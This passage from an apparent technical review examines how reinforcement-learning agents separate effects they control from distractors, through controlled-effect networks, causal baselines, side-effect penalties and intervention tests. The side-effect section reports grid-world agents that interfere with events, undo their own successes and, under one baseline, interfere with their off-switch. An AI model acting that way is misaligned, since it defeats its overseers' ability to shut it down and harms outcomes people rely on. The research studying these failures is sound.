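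The Controlled Effect Network clearly beat the attention model in all four worlds, though it made more mistakes with boxes than with the agent. In Montezuma's Revenge its F1 score fell during training, partly because of how F1 treats actions that change nothing. In those cases a model scores 1 if it marks no pixels and 0 if it marks even one. Early in training the network marked almost nothing, which was often correct. As it got better at finding real effects, it also began to mark a few stray pixels when there was no effect to find. Corcoll and colleagues found that most of its mistakes were close to the controlled object, so it was usually tracking the right object.

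The second test hid every part of the change that a model had not marked. A classifier then predicted from the remaining pixels whether each feature had increased, decreased or stayed the same. If the model marks the right pixels, the classifier should succeed for controlled features and fail for the spider and the skull. The table gives F1 scores with 95% confidence intervals.

| World | Feature | Controlled Effect Network | Attention model |
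|---|---|---|---|
| Spiders | Agent | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.47 ± 0.23 |
| Spiders | Spider (lower is better) | 0.35 ± 0.03 | 0.25 ± 0.03 |
| Clusters | Agent | 0.76 ± 0.41 | 0.28 ± 0.08 |
| Clusters | Box | 0.78 ± 0.37 | 0.32 ± 0.19 |
| Lights | Agent | 0.97 ± 0.01 | 0.33 ± 0.15 |
| Lights | Button | 0.93 ± 0.05 | 0.33 ± 0.01 |
| Lights | Light | 0.93 ± 0.04 | 0.41 ± 0.14 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Agent | 0.66 ± 0.08 | 0.42 ± 0.23 |
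| Montezuma's Revenge | Skull (lower is better) | 0.19 ± 0.03 | 0.20 ± 0.08 |

The Spiders result is the strongest evidence for the network. The classifier followed the agent perfectly, but on the spider it scored little better than the roughly 0.33 expected from guessing among three equally common answers. The Clusters result is less certain because the intervals for the boxes overlap, and the wide spread across three runs suggests that one run may have gone badly.

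Clusters and Lights also can't show whether a model separates controlled changes from uncontrolled ones, because they contain no uncontrolled changes. When the researchers hid nothing, the classifier scored 1.00 for every feature in both worlds, higher than with the network's masks, so subtracting one frame from the next would have been enough there. But the network had a harder task than subtraction, because it had to predict the change from the first frame and the action.

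The attention model predicted the action correctly about 88% of the time in every world, so its low scores don't mean that it failed to learn. It can recognise a move from a single patch of the image without marking the rest of the character, let alone a box. Corcoll and colleagues suspect that the low scores come from the mechanism that makes its attention sparse, although settings that should have spread the attention more widely didn't help. The wide gap in the table shows that attention to a few patches is a poor way to outline controlled objects, but it is weaker evidence about whether an inverse model's features contain information about them.

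### Reading the change from the features

The researchers addressed this question through a comparison with the plain inverse model. They froze each trained network and gave its internal features to a linear probe, a classifier that can only add up weighted features, which again had to predict how each object had changed. In an appendix to the journal version of their paper, which Mohamed reprints in full, they also tested an untrained Controlled Effect Network with random weights.

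| World | Feature | Controlled Effect Network | Same network, untrained | Inverse model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiders | Agent | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Spiders | Spider (lower is better) | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Clusters | Agent | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| Clusters | Box | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Lights | Agent | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Lights | Button | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Lights | Light | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
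| Montezuma's Revenge | Agent | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Skull (lower is better) | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

In Clusters, the untrained network scored far higher than the trained inverse model for the agent's movement because the two methods give the probe different information. The Controlled Effect Network's features come from the present frame and the action, while the inverse model's features come from the two frames without the action. An agent that chooses the action "left" usually moves left, so a probe can predict most of the movement from the action alone. Corcoll and colleagues give the same explanation. Nearly all of the gap between 0.97 and 0.56 is therefore due to the action being one of the network's inputs, and training added only 0.02.

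Training made more difference for the boxes, raising the network's score from 0.84 to 0.95. The trained network scored 0.18 higher than the inverse model, but 0.07 of that lead existed before training. The remaining 0.11 is better evidence that the network learned something about boxes, because the network has to detect whether a box is in the way as well as which action the agent took.

The difference in inputs also affects the spider scores. The Controlled Effect Network never receives the second frame, so its features can't reveal a random step that the spider has yet to take. The inverse model receives both frames, which makes it harder to ignore a distractor, but its features still contained little about the spider's movement, and it did almost as well as the network. The skull's score of 0.61 is inflated for both models because the skull stands still only when the character dies, which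 a probe can detect from the character's position. Without those moments, both scores fall to about 0.35.

### Do inverse models miss distant effects?

The inverse model scored 0.99 for the lights in Lights, as high as for the buttons next to the agent. These scores don't support Corcoll and Vicente's claim that an inverse model is local to the agent and ignores changes far away. The model was weak on nearby boxes, which fits the redundancy argument that distance matters less than whether the agent's own movement already reveals the action.

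The scores don't refute the claim either. A button and its light always switch on together, so a probe can predict the light's state from the button's, even if the inverse model's features contain nothing about the light itself. A better test would hide the buttons from the probe, or use buttons that look the same before and after the agent presses them.

The features may also have contained information about the lights for reasons unrelated to predicting actions. A lamp that switches on changes the same large patch of the image every time, and a linear probe might detect that change even in the features of an untrained encoder. Testing this would require an untrained inverse model that receives both frames. The untrained Controlled Effect Network can't be used for this test because it receives only the first frame.

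A low score on a linear probe is also hard to interpret, since a feature may contain the information in a form that the probe can't use. In the corridor where an inverse model needs only the remainder of each square's number after division by 3, a non-linear network can recognise every move from the two remainders. A linear probe can't do this, however the remainders are encoded, because it scores each frame separately and adds the results, while the direction depends on the combination. For example, remainder 1 in the second frame means a move to the right if the first remainder was 0, no move if it was 1, and a move to the left if it was 2.

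The inverse model's score of 0.56 for the agent in Clusters may be an example of this. A similar model that Mohamed trained in the same world predicted the action correctly about 90% of the time, which would be difficult without some information about where the agent went. A high score doesn't prove that the features are useful to an agent either, because it shows only that the probe can extract the information. The features would have to be tested with an agent to find out whether they help it.

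### Exploring with the network's features

Corcoll and colleagues combined the episodic bonus from Never Give Up with a standard learning algorithm. They compared a version that used features from an inverse model with one that used features from the controlled branch of their network.

The agent with the Controlled Effect Network spread its visits more evenly across the empty room than the agent with the inverse model, which lingered at the walls. Mohamed, who ran the agents for 2 million steps, explains that the network receives the action as an input and needs only the agent's current position to predict the next one. Walls therefore cause no special difficulty. Because the room contained no objects, this test can't show whether the network encourages an agent to move objects.

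The box-sorting task could show this. The researchers made Clusters harder by rewarding the agent only after it had dealt with all the boxes of one colour, with one point for each box it had placed correctly. They removed boxes that got stuck against a wall, with a penalty of 0.01, so that one bad push couldn't make the task impossible. Mohamed reports these approximate scores from three runs per agent:

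| Agent | After 4 million steps | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| No exploration bonus | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus with inverse model | 0.5 | 1 |
| Bonus with Controlled Effect Network | 4 | 5 |

This is the best evidence that the network's features are useful in practice. The inverse model was already predicting actions well early in training, so the gap isn't due to a failure to learn that task. The network also didn't need a random policy, since it learned from the agent's own experience.

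The explanation for the gap is less certain. Mohamed thinks that the inverse model gives all boxes much the same features, so the agent's bonus for boxes soon shrinks. But the controlled branch's features also depend on the action, while the inverse model's depend only on the observation, so an agent using the controlled branch can earn a bonus for trying a new action in a familiar place. That alone might lead it to push more boxes, even if its features didn't represent boxes any better. Giving the action to both versions would distinguish these explanations, as would testing a bonus based on the untrained network, which had already scored 0.84 for boxes.

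The advantage also disappeared in another task, where the agent had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal in a 16-by-16 grid. Both versions solved it in under a million steps and learned at almost the same speed, while the agent without a bonus needed more than 6 million. Mohamed attributes the similar speeds to the small number of objects. Another reason may be that picking up a key requires its own action in this kind of environment. The key's disappearance then helps to identify the action, so representing it improves an inverse model's predictions.

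Corcoll and colleagues became more cautious about exploration between versions of their paper. The February 2022 preprint had these tests in its main text. In the journal version, published that July, they moved the tests to an appendix, described using the network for exploration as future work, and claimed in the abstract only that the network identifies controlled effects precisely. They also added the tests with untrained networks, which weaken the comparison with the inverse model but make the results much easier to interpret.

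### Why CEHRL learned faster

In CEHRL's main test, only that method learned the task with the chest, but the test also combined several of CEHRL's advantages. Corcoll and Vicente compared the methods by training time instead of number of steps, because each CEHRL step trains several networks and takes longer.

Of the six hours that CEHRL spent learning effects, it needed three to master the basic ones, such as moving and turning. Effects that combine a few of these took five hours, and the most complex took all six. After that, it needed half an hour per task, while the standard algorithm averaged 2.5 hours on the two easier ones. If further tasks in the same world were equally hard, the six hours of preparation would pay for themselves after three tasks:

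6 + 3 × 0.5 = 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 hours

The preparation is immediately worthwhile for a task that the standard algorithm can't learn at all. But CEHRL's solutions weren't the fastest possible, because the low-level policy stayed fixed while the agent learned the task.

The comparison doesn't show how much of this is due to isolating controlled effects. CEHRL also had goals to pursue, a period of practice without rewards, and a second copy of each step that let it learn from failed attempts. The standard algorithm had none of these and explored by sometimes acting at random. The researchers didn't compare CEHRL with any agent that had an exploration bonus or with another method that learns skills first.

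The discount factor may have put the standard algorithm at a further disadvantage. Corcoll and Vicente list a single value, 0.85, for all their models. With that value, a reward 30 actions away keeps less than 1% of its value (0.85³⁰ ≈ 0.008), so an agent that chooses one action at a time has almost nothing to learn from. CEHRL's task policy chooses whole effects, and a reward three effects away keeps 61%. Dividing a task into longer steps is a real advantage of such methods, but a discount factor closer to 1 might have helped the standard algorithm with the hardest task.

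The test with demons isolates the effect of the subtraction better, because both agents used CEHRL and differed only in whether their goals were controlled or total effects. The demons moved along a horizontal line in some versions and in a circle in others. In both, only the agent whose goals were controlled effects coped with more than one demon.

This is good evidence that ignoring uncontrolled change helps when an agent uses effects as goals and has to match them exactly. A simpler fix might also work, such as a goal that specifies only what should happen to the ball. The demons also moved in regular patterns, which a forward model can learn, so the test doesn't show how well CEHRL works with a distractor that moves at random.

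Corcoll and Vicente (2022) published the method at a conference on causal learning, in *Disentangling Controlled Effects for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. They still claim more efficient exploration and faster task learning in that paper's abstract, but not in the journal abstract for the Controlled Effect Network.

### Missing comparisons

The Controlled Effect Network's tests lack an obvious comparison with an ordinary forward model, which would show what the normal branch contributes. Corcoll and colleagues varied the weight of the normal branch's loss but don't report results without the branch. An ordinary forward model might do just as well in Clusters and Lights, where the agent controls everything that changes. It would probably do worse in Spiders, because it would predict a faint average of the spider's possible moves, and these pixels would exceed the low threshold for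 being counted as controlled.

The tests also don't compare the network with other measures that contrast alternative actions, such as causal action influence. The attention model and the plain inverse model both predict the action, so beating them doesn't show that subtracting the mean is the best way to compare actions.

Random actions also made the main tests easier, because they ensured that the data covered every alternative and that the agent's choices were unrelated to the spider's. None of the four worlds contained a distractor correlated with the action, a problem that a 2026 benchmark with confounded distractors was built to test. Random play rarely gets far in Montezuma's Revenge, so the data from that world, the most complex of the four, probably covered a narrow range of situations.

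No independent group appears to have repeated these experiments. Mohamed's thesis is the closest thing to a follow-up, but he helped to develop the network, and Corcoll and Vicente supervised him. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025) later took up the idea of learning a hierarchy of goals from causes and effects. Their method represents subgoals as a causal graph and chooses which of them to pursue, whereas CEHRL picks its practice goals at random.

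## Which outcome should an action be compared with?

The Controlled Effect Network subtracts the average outcome over all actions, while CEHRL subtracts the most common one. Both are estimates of what would normally have happened, but they can differ for the same event. Other baselines are possible, such as the outcome of doing nothing. The bomb example from Corcoll and colleagues shows how much the choice of baseline matters.

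### One bomb, several baselines

The agent loses one health point to the bomb if it stays or goes left, and none if it moves away by going right, up or down. The table shows the normal change in health under each baseline, and the effect that remains after subtracting it.

| Baseline | Normal change in health | Effect of staying | Effect of moving away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | −1 | 0 | +1 |
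| Mean over the five actions | −0.4 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Mode over the five actions | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Usual policy of an agent that escapes 90% of the time | −0.1 | −0.9 | +0.1 |
| Usual policy of an agent that escapes 10% of the time | −0.9 | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| The same scene without the bomb | 0 | −1 | 0 |

If the baseline is doing nothing, the agent gets credit for escaping the bomb but no blame for staying. If the baseline is its usual policy, it gets little blame for a mistake it makes often. If the baseline is the same situation without the bomb, the numbers look plausible, but they measure the bomb's effect on the agent's health rather than the effect of the agent's choice.

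The mean and the mode depend on which actions are on the list. Suppose a designer adds two actions, "wait" and "crouch", that also leave the agent where it is. The agent now loses health after four of the seven actions, so the mean falls to −0.57 and the mode to −1. With the mode as the baseline, the effect of staying changes from −1 to 0 and the effect of moving away changes from 0 to +1, even though the bomb and the agent's chance of escape are the same as before.

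Comparing an action with one named alternative avoids this problem. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines harm this way, so an action that works better on average still harms a person if the alternative would have given that person a better outcome. But someone has to choose the alternative, and the choice affects the result. Staying beside the bomb loses a point compared with going right but loses nothing compared with going left.

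The formula from Corcoll and colleagues subtracts the mean, so it gives moving right +0.4 for health as well as credit for the agent's change of position. They say, however, that the formula treats an unchanged health bar as normal, so moving right would get credit only for the change of position. That would be true if the formula subtracted the mode over five actions. It wouldn't be true of the mode over only the three actions they mention (left, right and stay), because two of the three reduce health.

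Their judgement seems to rest on an expectation that health stays the same unless something goes wrong, and this expectation doesn't come from the list of actions. A baseline of "no change" would match it, but subtracting that baseline would leave the total effect, so the agent would again get credit for the spider's steps.

The choice of baseline matters less when the baseline only makes learning less noisy, as in COMA. *Look Back* uses the predicted returns of alternative actions to separate an action's effect from luck. The method is unbiased if the predictions are exact, and otherwise the model's error bounds the bias. The choice matters more when the aim is to identify what the agent caused, because the answer depends on the baseline.

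### Why people blame the lightning

The idea of a normal outcome comes from research on how people choose among causes. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that "normal" can be descriptive, meaning what usually happens, or prescriptive, meaning what ought to happen according to a law, a moral duty, a company policy or the way a machine is supposed to work. The mean and mode baselines use only the descriptive sense.

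An experiment by Knobe and Fraser in 2008 shows that the prescriptive sense matters to people. Participants read about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, but both usually do. One morning, Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later, the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left. Each participant rated one of two statements on a scale from −3 (completely disagree) to +3 (completely agree). The average rating was 2.2 for "Professor Smith caused the problem" and −1.2 for the same statement about the assistant.

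The problem would not have occurred if either of them had left a pen, and both did something common. Only the professor broke a rule, so a baseline based just on how often people take pens could not explain the ratings.

Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment in 2010 with a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. The professor got 4.05 and the assistant 2.51, a smaller but still statistically significant gap. In a second version of the story, professors were allowed to take pens too. The professor's rating fell to 3.0, and the assistant's rose to 3.53 although the assistant had done the same thing. People therefore seem to judge causes partly by comparing them with one another.

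Halpern and Hitchcock use normality to decide which alternatives to consider, and don't subtract anything. Suppose a match starts a fire that also needed oxygen. The match counts as a cause because a world with oxygen but no lit match has no fire and is at least as normal as the actual world. A world without oxygen would have no fire either, but it is too abnormal to count. In a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, a world without oxygen is normal, so the oxygen can be a cause. If several events pass the test, the best cause is the one whose alternative is most normal.

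By this test, staying beside the bomb caused the agent to lose health if moving away and keeping its health is at least as normal as staying and losing it. Adding useless actions doesn't change the result, but someone has to rank the possibilities by how normal they are.

The ranking is especially disputed when the supposed cause is a failure to act. In another of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples, a homeowner goes on holiday in hot weather, a neighbour doesn't water her flowers, and they die. If not acting is always more normal than acting, the neighbour's failure is never a cause, whereas if the two are equally normal, the failure of every neighbour in the street is a cause. A third view makes the answer depend on whether the neighbour had promised to water the flowers. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025) cites several studies in which people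 were more likely to call someone a cause for acting than for failing to act.

The example also raises a version of the problem with the usual-policy baseline, which is whether a neighbour who promised to help is less to blame if they are known to be unreliable. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that people would see such a neighbour as less of a cause, and hold the homeowner partly responsible for choosing badly, even if the neighbour is just as morally culpable.

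Some philosophers reject such distinctions. John Stuart Mill argued that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and that we have no right to single out one of them. Halpern and Hitchcock agree that the structural equations are objective and treat all conditions alike, but they think judgements of actual causation have a more practical purpose, such as finding out what to correct, and that norms can properly influence them. The norm has to be known beforehand, though. A rule such as "don't cause problems" doesn't help, because we would need to know who caused the problem before we could say who broke the rule.

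### Penalties for side effects

AI safety researchers face the same choice of baseline when they try to stop agents from doing unnecessary damage. A robot with the task of carrying a box across a room may break a vase on the way if its reward doesn't mention vases. One remedy is to subtract a penalty for changing the environment:

reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far apart the two states are, and β sets the size of the penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared three baselines in small grid worlds. Each baseline can encourage a different kind of bad behaviour.

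| Baseline state | Bad behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Preventing changes that the agent didn't cause | Taking sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it |
| The state if the agent had never acted | Undoing its own success | Saving a vase from falling off a belt, collecting the reward, then putting it back |
| The state if the agent had skipped only its last action | Ignoring harm it has already set in motion | Leaving the front door open, so that the wind knocks over a vase |

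The first two behaviours appeared in the experiments of Krakovna and colleagues. In the sushi world, two of the three measures they tried for d made the agent take the sushi when the baseline was the starting state, while both inaction baselines led to nearly perfect behaviour. In the vase world, the baseline of never acting often made the agent put the vase back on the belt, because it was penalised for as long as the vase was safe. Some versions that penalised only irreversible losses avoided this, since the agent can reverse taking the vase off the belt. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on d as well as on the baseline.

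The baseline that skips only the last action, called stepwise inaction, comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*. Their method gives the agent a set of extra tasks with random rewards and penalises any change in how well it could do them:

penalty = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

Qᵢ is the value of an action for the i-th extra task. The full method, with a perfect model of the environment, got the best possible outcome in all five grid worlds. When only the baseline was changed, to the starting state, the agent stopped a pallet from reaching a person in one world and interfered with its off-switch in another. With the baseline of never acting, it put a rescued vase back on the belt.

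Stepwise inaction can miss delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands, it breaks in the baseline too. The usual solution is to simulate the futures that follow from the action and from inaction, with the agent doing nothing after that step in either case.

This doesn't solve every case. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to open a door to go shopping. When it opens the door, it receives a penalty because the simulation predicts that the wind will break a vase. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent later closes the door. Once the agent is outside, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close the door.

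They recommend comparing with inaction from the start instead, which gives the agent a reason to close the door but can also encourage it to undo its own success. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain why neither baseline is enough. Closing the door undoes a by-product of getting to the shop, whereas putting the vase back on the belt undoes the purpose of the task. The agent should do only the first, but comparing with inaction from the start encourages both, and the other baseline encourages neither. *Low impact agency* (2023) describes another option, which is to compare with a future in which the agent takes no more actions. This is meant to avoid both interference and offsetting, but the agent has to look far enough ahead to catch delayed effects.

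Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at almost any moment leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that a penalty based on stepwise inaction would not discourage the agent from spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would spill it anyway. Lindner and colleagues think the baseline should be a safe policy, but Krakovna and colleagues think it should represent what happens by default, even if the result is bad, because the agent doesn't cause that result.

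The disagreement partly reflects different purposes. Turner and colleagues compare actions with doing nothing, and they see an advantage in never penalizing inaction, since such a penalty could push an agent to interfere with events that don't concern it. Corcoll and Vicente reject this baseline because their agent needs to learn the consequences of doing nothing.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses stepwise inaction but penalises only changes for the worse. In 2021, Kosoy proposed another reference point for agents that can hand any decision to a human, namely the expected performance of an agent that always does so. The car would then be compared with a human driver instead of with nobody at the wheel. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) discusses this proposal alongside the inaction baselines.

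### Blame for a fire that would have happened anyway

*Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (Herlau, 2022) proposes penalising an agent only for harm it is to blame for. In the paper's example, an agent can camp at a safe site for a reward of 10 or at an unsafe but easier site for 20. Camping at the unsafe site burns down the forest, which gives a reward of −100. But if the agent camps at the safe site, an arsonist will eventually burn the forest down anyway. The total is −90 for the safe site and −80 for the unsafe one, so an ordinary agent learns to start the fire itself.

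Herlau's method first uses Halpern and Pearl's definition to find the actual causes of the fire. It then works out how far the agent is to blame for each cause:

blame = 1 − (expected time until the event after this action) / (longest time the agent could have delayed it)

If an action brings about the event in one step and the agent could have delayed it for ten, the blame is 0.9. Unlike a one-step baseline, the method stores the longest possible delay from earlier steps, so an agent can't escape blame for a disastrous action by behaving well while the disaster unfolds.

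The method multiplies the penalty for the fire by the agent's blame. In the experiment, the agent's blame was 0.989 for its own unsafe campfire and 0.002 for the arsonist's actions, so the total training rewards were roughly −79 for the unsafe site and 10 for the safe one. The 50 agents trained this way chose the safe site. Under the original rewards, they averaged −90, while ordinary agents averaged −80. When the agent's actions sometimes failed, its blame for the unsafe campfire fell to 0.74.

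For the bomb, this baseline would be the action that protects the agent's health for longest, so adding useless actions to the list would make no difference. The standard is strict because any action that brings the harm closer than necessary incurs some blame, however serious the drawbacks of the best alternative. Herlau counts those drawbacks in the reward but not in the blame. The designer also has to supply the causal model and say which outcome is bad, and the method's only test was this one small problem.

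### Removing an object

The baseline without the bomb resembles a method for finding out which objects affect one another. Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, say that one object interacts with another if

P(second object's next state | scene) ≠ P(second object's next state | same scene without the first object)

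If a red ball and a blue ball bounce off each other, for example, removing the red ball changes the blue ball's path. This comparison requires a model that can predict what happens when an object is missing, but not a list of alternative actions or a decision about what is normal.

Chuck and colleagues train a forward model on episodes that contain different subsets of the objects, using a mask to specify which ones the model should leave out. For each step, they compare the probabilities the model gives the actual outcome with and without a given object. In an unfamiliar scene, this comparison can wrongly suggest that the object affected the outcome, because the model may give the outcome a low probability only for lack of training on similar scenes. They therefore train a second network to recognise interactions, and alternate between training it and using its results to retrain the forward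 model. For environments where objects are never missing, they suggest a way to simulate an object's absence.

Chuck and colleagues use the method to improve hindsight relabelling, in which an agent learns from a failed attempt by treating the result as if it had been the goal. If a robot never touches a block, relabelling counts the block's unchanged position as a success, and the robot learns to leave blocks alone. They therefore keep only attempts in which the robot's actions affected the block, directly or through other objects. Checking whether the object moved isn't enough in a game such as air hockey, where the puck also moves on its own. With this filter, agents needed as little as a quarter of the experience to learn.

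Like the simple counterfactual test for causes, removing an object fails to detect the agent's push if a motor would have moved the box anyway. Removing the bomb also can't show an agent that it could have escaped, so the agent still has to compare its own actions to find that out.

### Taking the baseline from a norm

Some recent work compares an action with what a norm prescribes. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) measures how responsible one moving agent is for another's path by comparing the agent's action with its "move de rigueur", the action others would expect from it given social, legal or cultural norms. The simplest such norm is to keep the same speed and direction, but people usually expect someone to slow down if another person is in the way. A driver who heads straight at a pedestrian without braking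 follows the first norm but violates the second, so the driver counts as responsible only if the second is the baseline.

Duties can determine which failures to act count as causes. *AUDITA* (2026), a method for investigating bad outcomes in systems of several AI agents, uses an agent's duties to determine when to represent its failure to act as a possible cause. This resembles the view that a neighbour's failure to water the flowers is a cause only if the neighbour had promised to water them.

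An agent can also learn norms from others. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026), agents state what they consider obligatory, optional or forbidden, and the method infers their views on related actions from these statements. The method still needs a default for cases where nobody has said anything. The paper recommends forbidding sensitive actions by default, such as sharing a user's information, and permitting simple ones, such as walking or sitting.

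## What if the agent's actions are correlated with things it does not control?

An agent has to estimate what its other actions would have led to before it can subtract any baseline, and recorded data can make this estimate wrong. For example, suppose the human player who usually walked the same way as the spider only ever went left or right in the recordings. On average, the spider moved 0.6 squares left after "left" and 0.6 squares right after "right". A Controlled Effect Network trained on these recordings would learn that going left moves the spider 0.6 squares left, although the true effect is zero. More recordings wouldn't help, because they would contain the same correlation.

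### A distractor that looks more controllable than the real thing

Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, show how far this can go with a linear example. A hidden cause C, drawn from a standard bell curve, influences both the action a and a distractor d. The action influences s′, the next value of another variable:

a = C + noise

d = C + noise

s′ = βa + noise

Suppose β is 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.25 for a and d, and 3.75 for s′. For bell curves with correlation r, the mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − r²), which gives these results:

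| Variable | Correlation with the action | Shared information | Average when the recorded action is 2 | Average when someone sets the action to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s′ (controlled) | 0.5 | 0.21 bits | 2 | 2 |
| d (distractor) | 0.8 | 0.74 bits | 1.6 | 0 |

Ranking variables by how much information they share with the action would put the distractor first. The difference shows only in the last column, because setting the action cuts its link to C.

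### When recordings are enough

Recorded data can still give the right answer under two main conditions. Yang and colleagues use these conditions to prove that the recorded and interventional probabilities are equal. First, the record must include everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. Recording every input to the behaviour policy, the rule that chose the recorded actions, is enough. Second, the behaviour policy must sometimes have chosen each action in every situation of interest.

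If the recordings showed which way the spider was about to walk, both conditions would hold for the human player. One could then correct the data with inverse propensity weighting, which Bareinboim and colleagues describe. This method divides each record's weight by the probability that the policy would choose that action in that situation. Of 100 "left" actions, 80 came with a spider going left and 20 with a spider going right. The player chose "left" with probability 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, so the weights add up to 80/0.8 = 100 and 20/0.2 = 100. After weighting, the spider goes left half the time, as it should.

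The second condition matters in the case of the physicians who gave treatment A only to older patients. Recording the patients' ages would remove the confounding, but the data would still contain no young patients on treatment A.

A hidden variable does not confound the effect of an action if it affects only the outcome. For example, if neither a robot nor its designer knows a block's mass, the mass makes the result of a push uncertain, but it can't have influenced the decision to push. The same recordings can be safe for a learner that has all of the behaviour policy's inputs and misleading for one that lacks some of them.

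### Pong without the opponent

In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) created such a case in the video game Pong. An expert agent saw the whole screen, while the learner saw recordings in which a mask hid the opponent and the score. The expert tended to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so centre shots looked better in the recordings than they were.

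Two standard agents trained on these recordings failed to learn an effective policy. A third, trained by playing the masked game instead, also failed, so confounding wasn't the only difficulty.

Li and colleagues' method assumes that every action the expert didn't take would have had the worst possible outcome. Suppose a single shot decides each point. The expert plays 30% of shots to the centre and wins 90% of those, and plays the other 70% to the edge and wins 60% of those. A learner that simply compared these win rates would choose the centre. But nobody knows how centre shots would have done when the expert chose the edge. If they had all failed, always playing to the centre would win only 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% of points. The same calculation gives 42% for the edge, so the method chooses the edge.

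This method beat the standard algorithm in twelve Atari games with similar masks. But it can reject a good action, since always playing to the centre might win up to 97% of points in this example. It also doesn't identify what the agent controls. An agent that can act for itself can find this out more directly by choosing some of its actions at random.

### Interventional Boundary Discovery

Liu and colleagues turn random actions into a statistical test called Interventional Boundary Discovery (IBD). The agent observes a list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, and IBD decides which of them its actions can affect. The procedure has five steps:

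1. Record 80 runs of 200 steps under a probe policy. By default, this policy makes wave-like movements that depend weakly on the state, and it needs no training.
2. Record another 80 runs from the same distribution of starting states, with every action drawn at random from the full range.
3. For each variable in each run, calculate how far it moves on average over 1, 5 and 10 steps, ignoring the direction.
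4. For each variable and each of these horizons, test whether the average movement differs between the two sets of runs.
5. Correct the results for the number of tests, and keep the variables that still show a difference.

The correction is necessary because any test can give a false positive by chance. With 50 distractors and a 5% error rate, testing at a single horizon would produce 2.5 false discoveries on average. IBD first multiplies each variable's smallest p-value by three, because it tests each variable at three horizons. It then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is designed to keep the expected share of distractors among the selected variables below 5%.

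IBD can work even if the probe runs are confounded. For example, one set of runs could come from the player who follows the spider, and the other from random actions. The spider's steps would have the same distribution in both sets, so IBD would leave the spider out, barring chance errors. The agent's own position would be distributed differently in the two sets, so it would pass the test.

Comparing whole runs can also detect delayed effects that comparing single steps misses. If a button opens a door three steps later, the Controlled Effect Network finds no effect on the door, whereas IBD can find one if the two policies press the button at different rates. But IBD shows only that the agent can affect the door, not which action opened it on a particular occasion.

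### What the test assumes and what it misses

Liu and colleagues state four assumptions:

- Each variable is either fully controllable or fully independent of the agent.
- Someone can override the agent's actions while the data are collected.
- The causal structure stays the same during this time.
- If actions affect a variable, the effect shows up in the chosen measure of movement.

The first assumption turned out to be less strict than it sounds. When the researchers added variables whose movement was partly controlled by the agent and partly independent of it, IBD found all of them once the controlled part made up about 5% of the mixture.

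The fourth assumption fails in the hidden-coin world, where IBD, like causal action influence, would miss the agent's effect on the spider.

By default, it also misses more ordinary effects. Step 3 measures only a reading's fluctuations, so it can miss an action that raises the reading's average level without changing the size of the fluctuations. Liu and colleagues added six variables of this kind to each of three tasks, and the default test found between 0% and 7% of them. A second test, which compared each variable's average level, found them all but missed many of the variables that the default test had found. Using both tests gave the best results on all three tasks. The researchers recommend using both when nobody knows how actions affect the variables, although their main results use the default test alone.

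### Up to 100 distractors

The benchmark uses six simulated control tasks with between 5 and 24 real variables. Liu and colleagues added 6 distractors at the easy level, 50 at the medium level and 100 at the hard level. The easy distractors fluctuate independently. The medium and hard levels also include distractors that match the statistical properties of real variables, and some that drift over an episode, as rewards often do. Three tasks appear at all three levels and the other three only at the medium level, for a total of 12 settings.

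After IBD selected the variables, a standard algorithm learned each task from them in 300,000 steps. The researchers compared this with learning from the full observation, from variables selected by mutual information, and from exactly the real variables, selected by an oracle. The table shows average returns over five runs.

| Task | Distractors | Full observation | Mutual information | IBD | Oracle |
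|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reacher_hard | 50 | 12 | 12 | 929 | 925 |
| cheetah_run | 50 | 113 | 38 | 479 | 472 |
| walker_walk | 50 | 902 | 129 | 792 | 785 |
| walker_walk | 100 | 414 | 87 | 842 | 785 |
| finger_spin | 50 | 365 | 1 | 587 | 775 |
| hopper_hop | 50 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The researchers report that IBD matched the oracle in 11 of the 12 settings. How much this helped depended on the task. Without any selection, the agent coped with 50 distractors in the walker task, which has 24 real variables, but the same number made reacher_hard, which has only six, impossible to learn. In hopper_hop even the oracle's agent failed, so distractors weren't the main problem.

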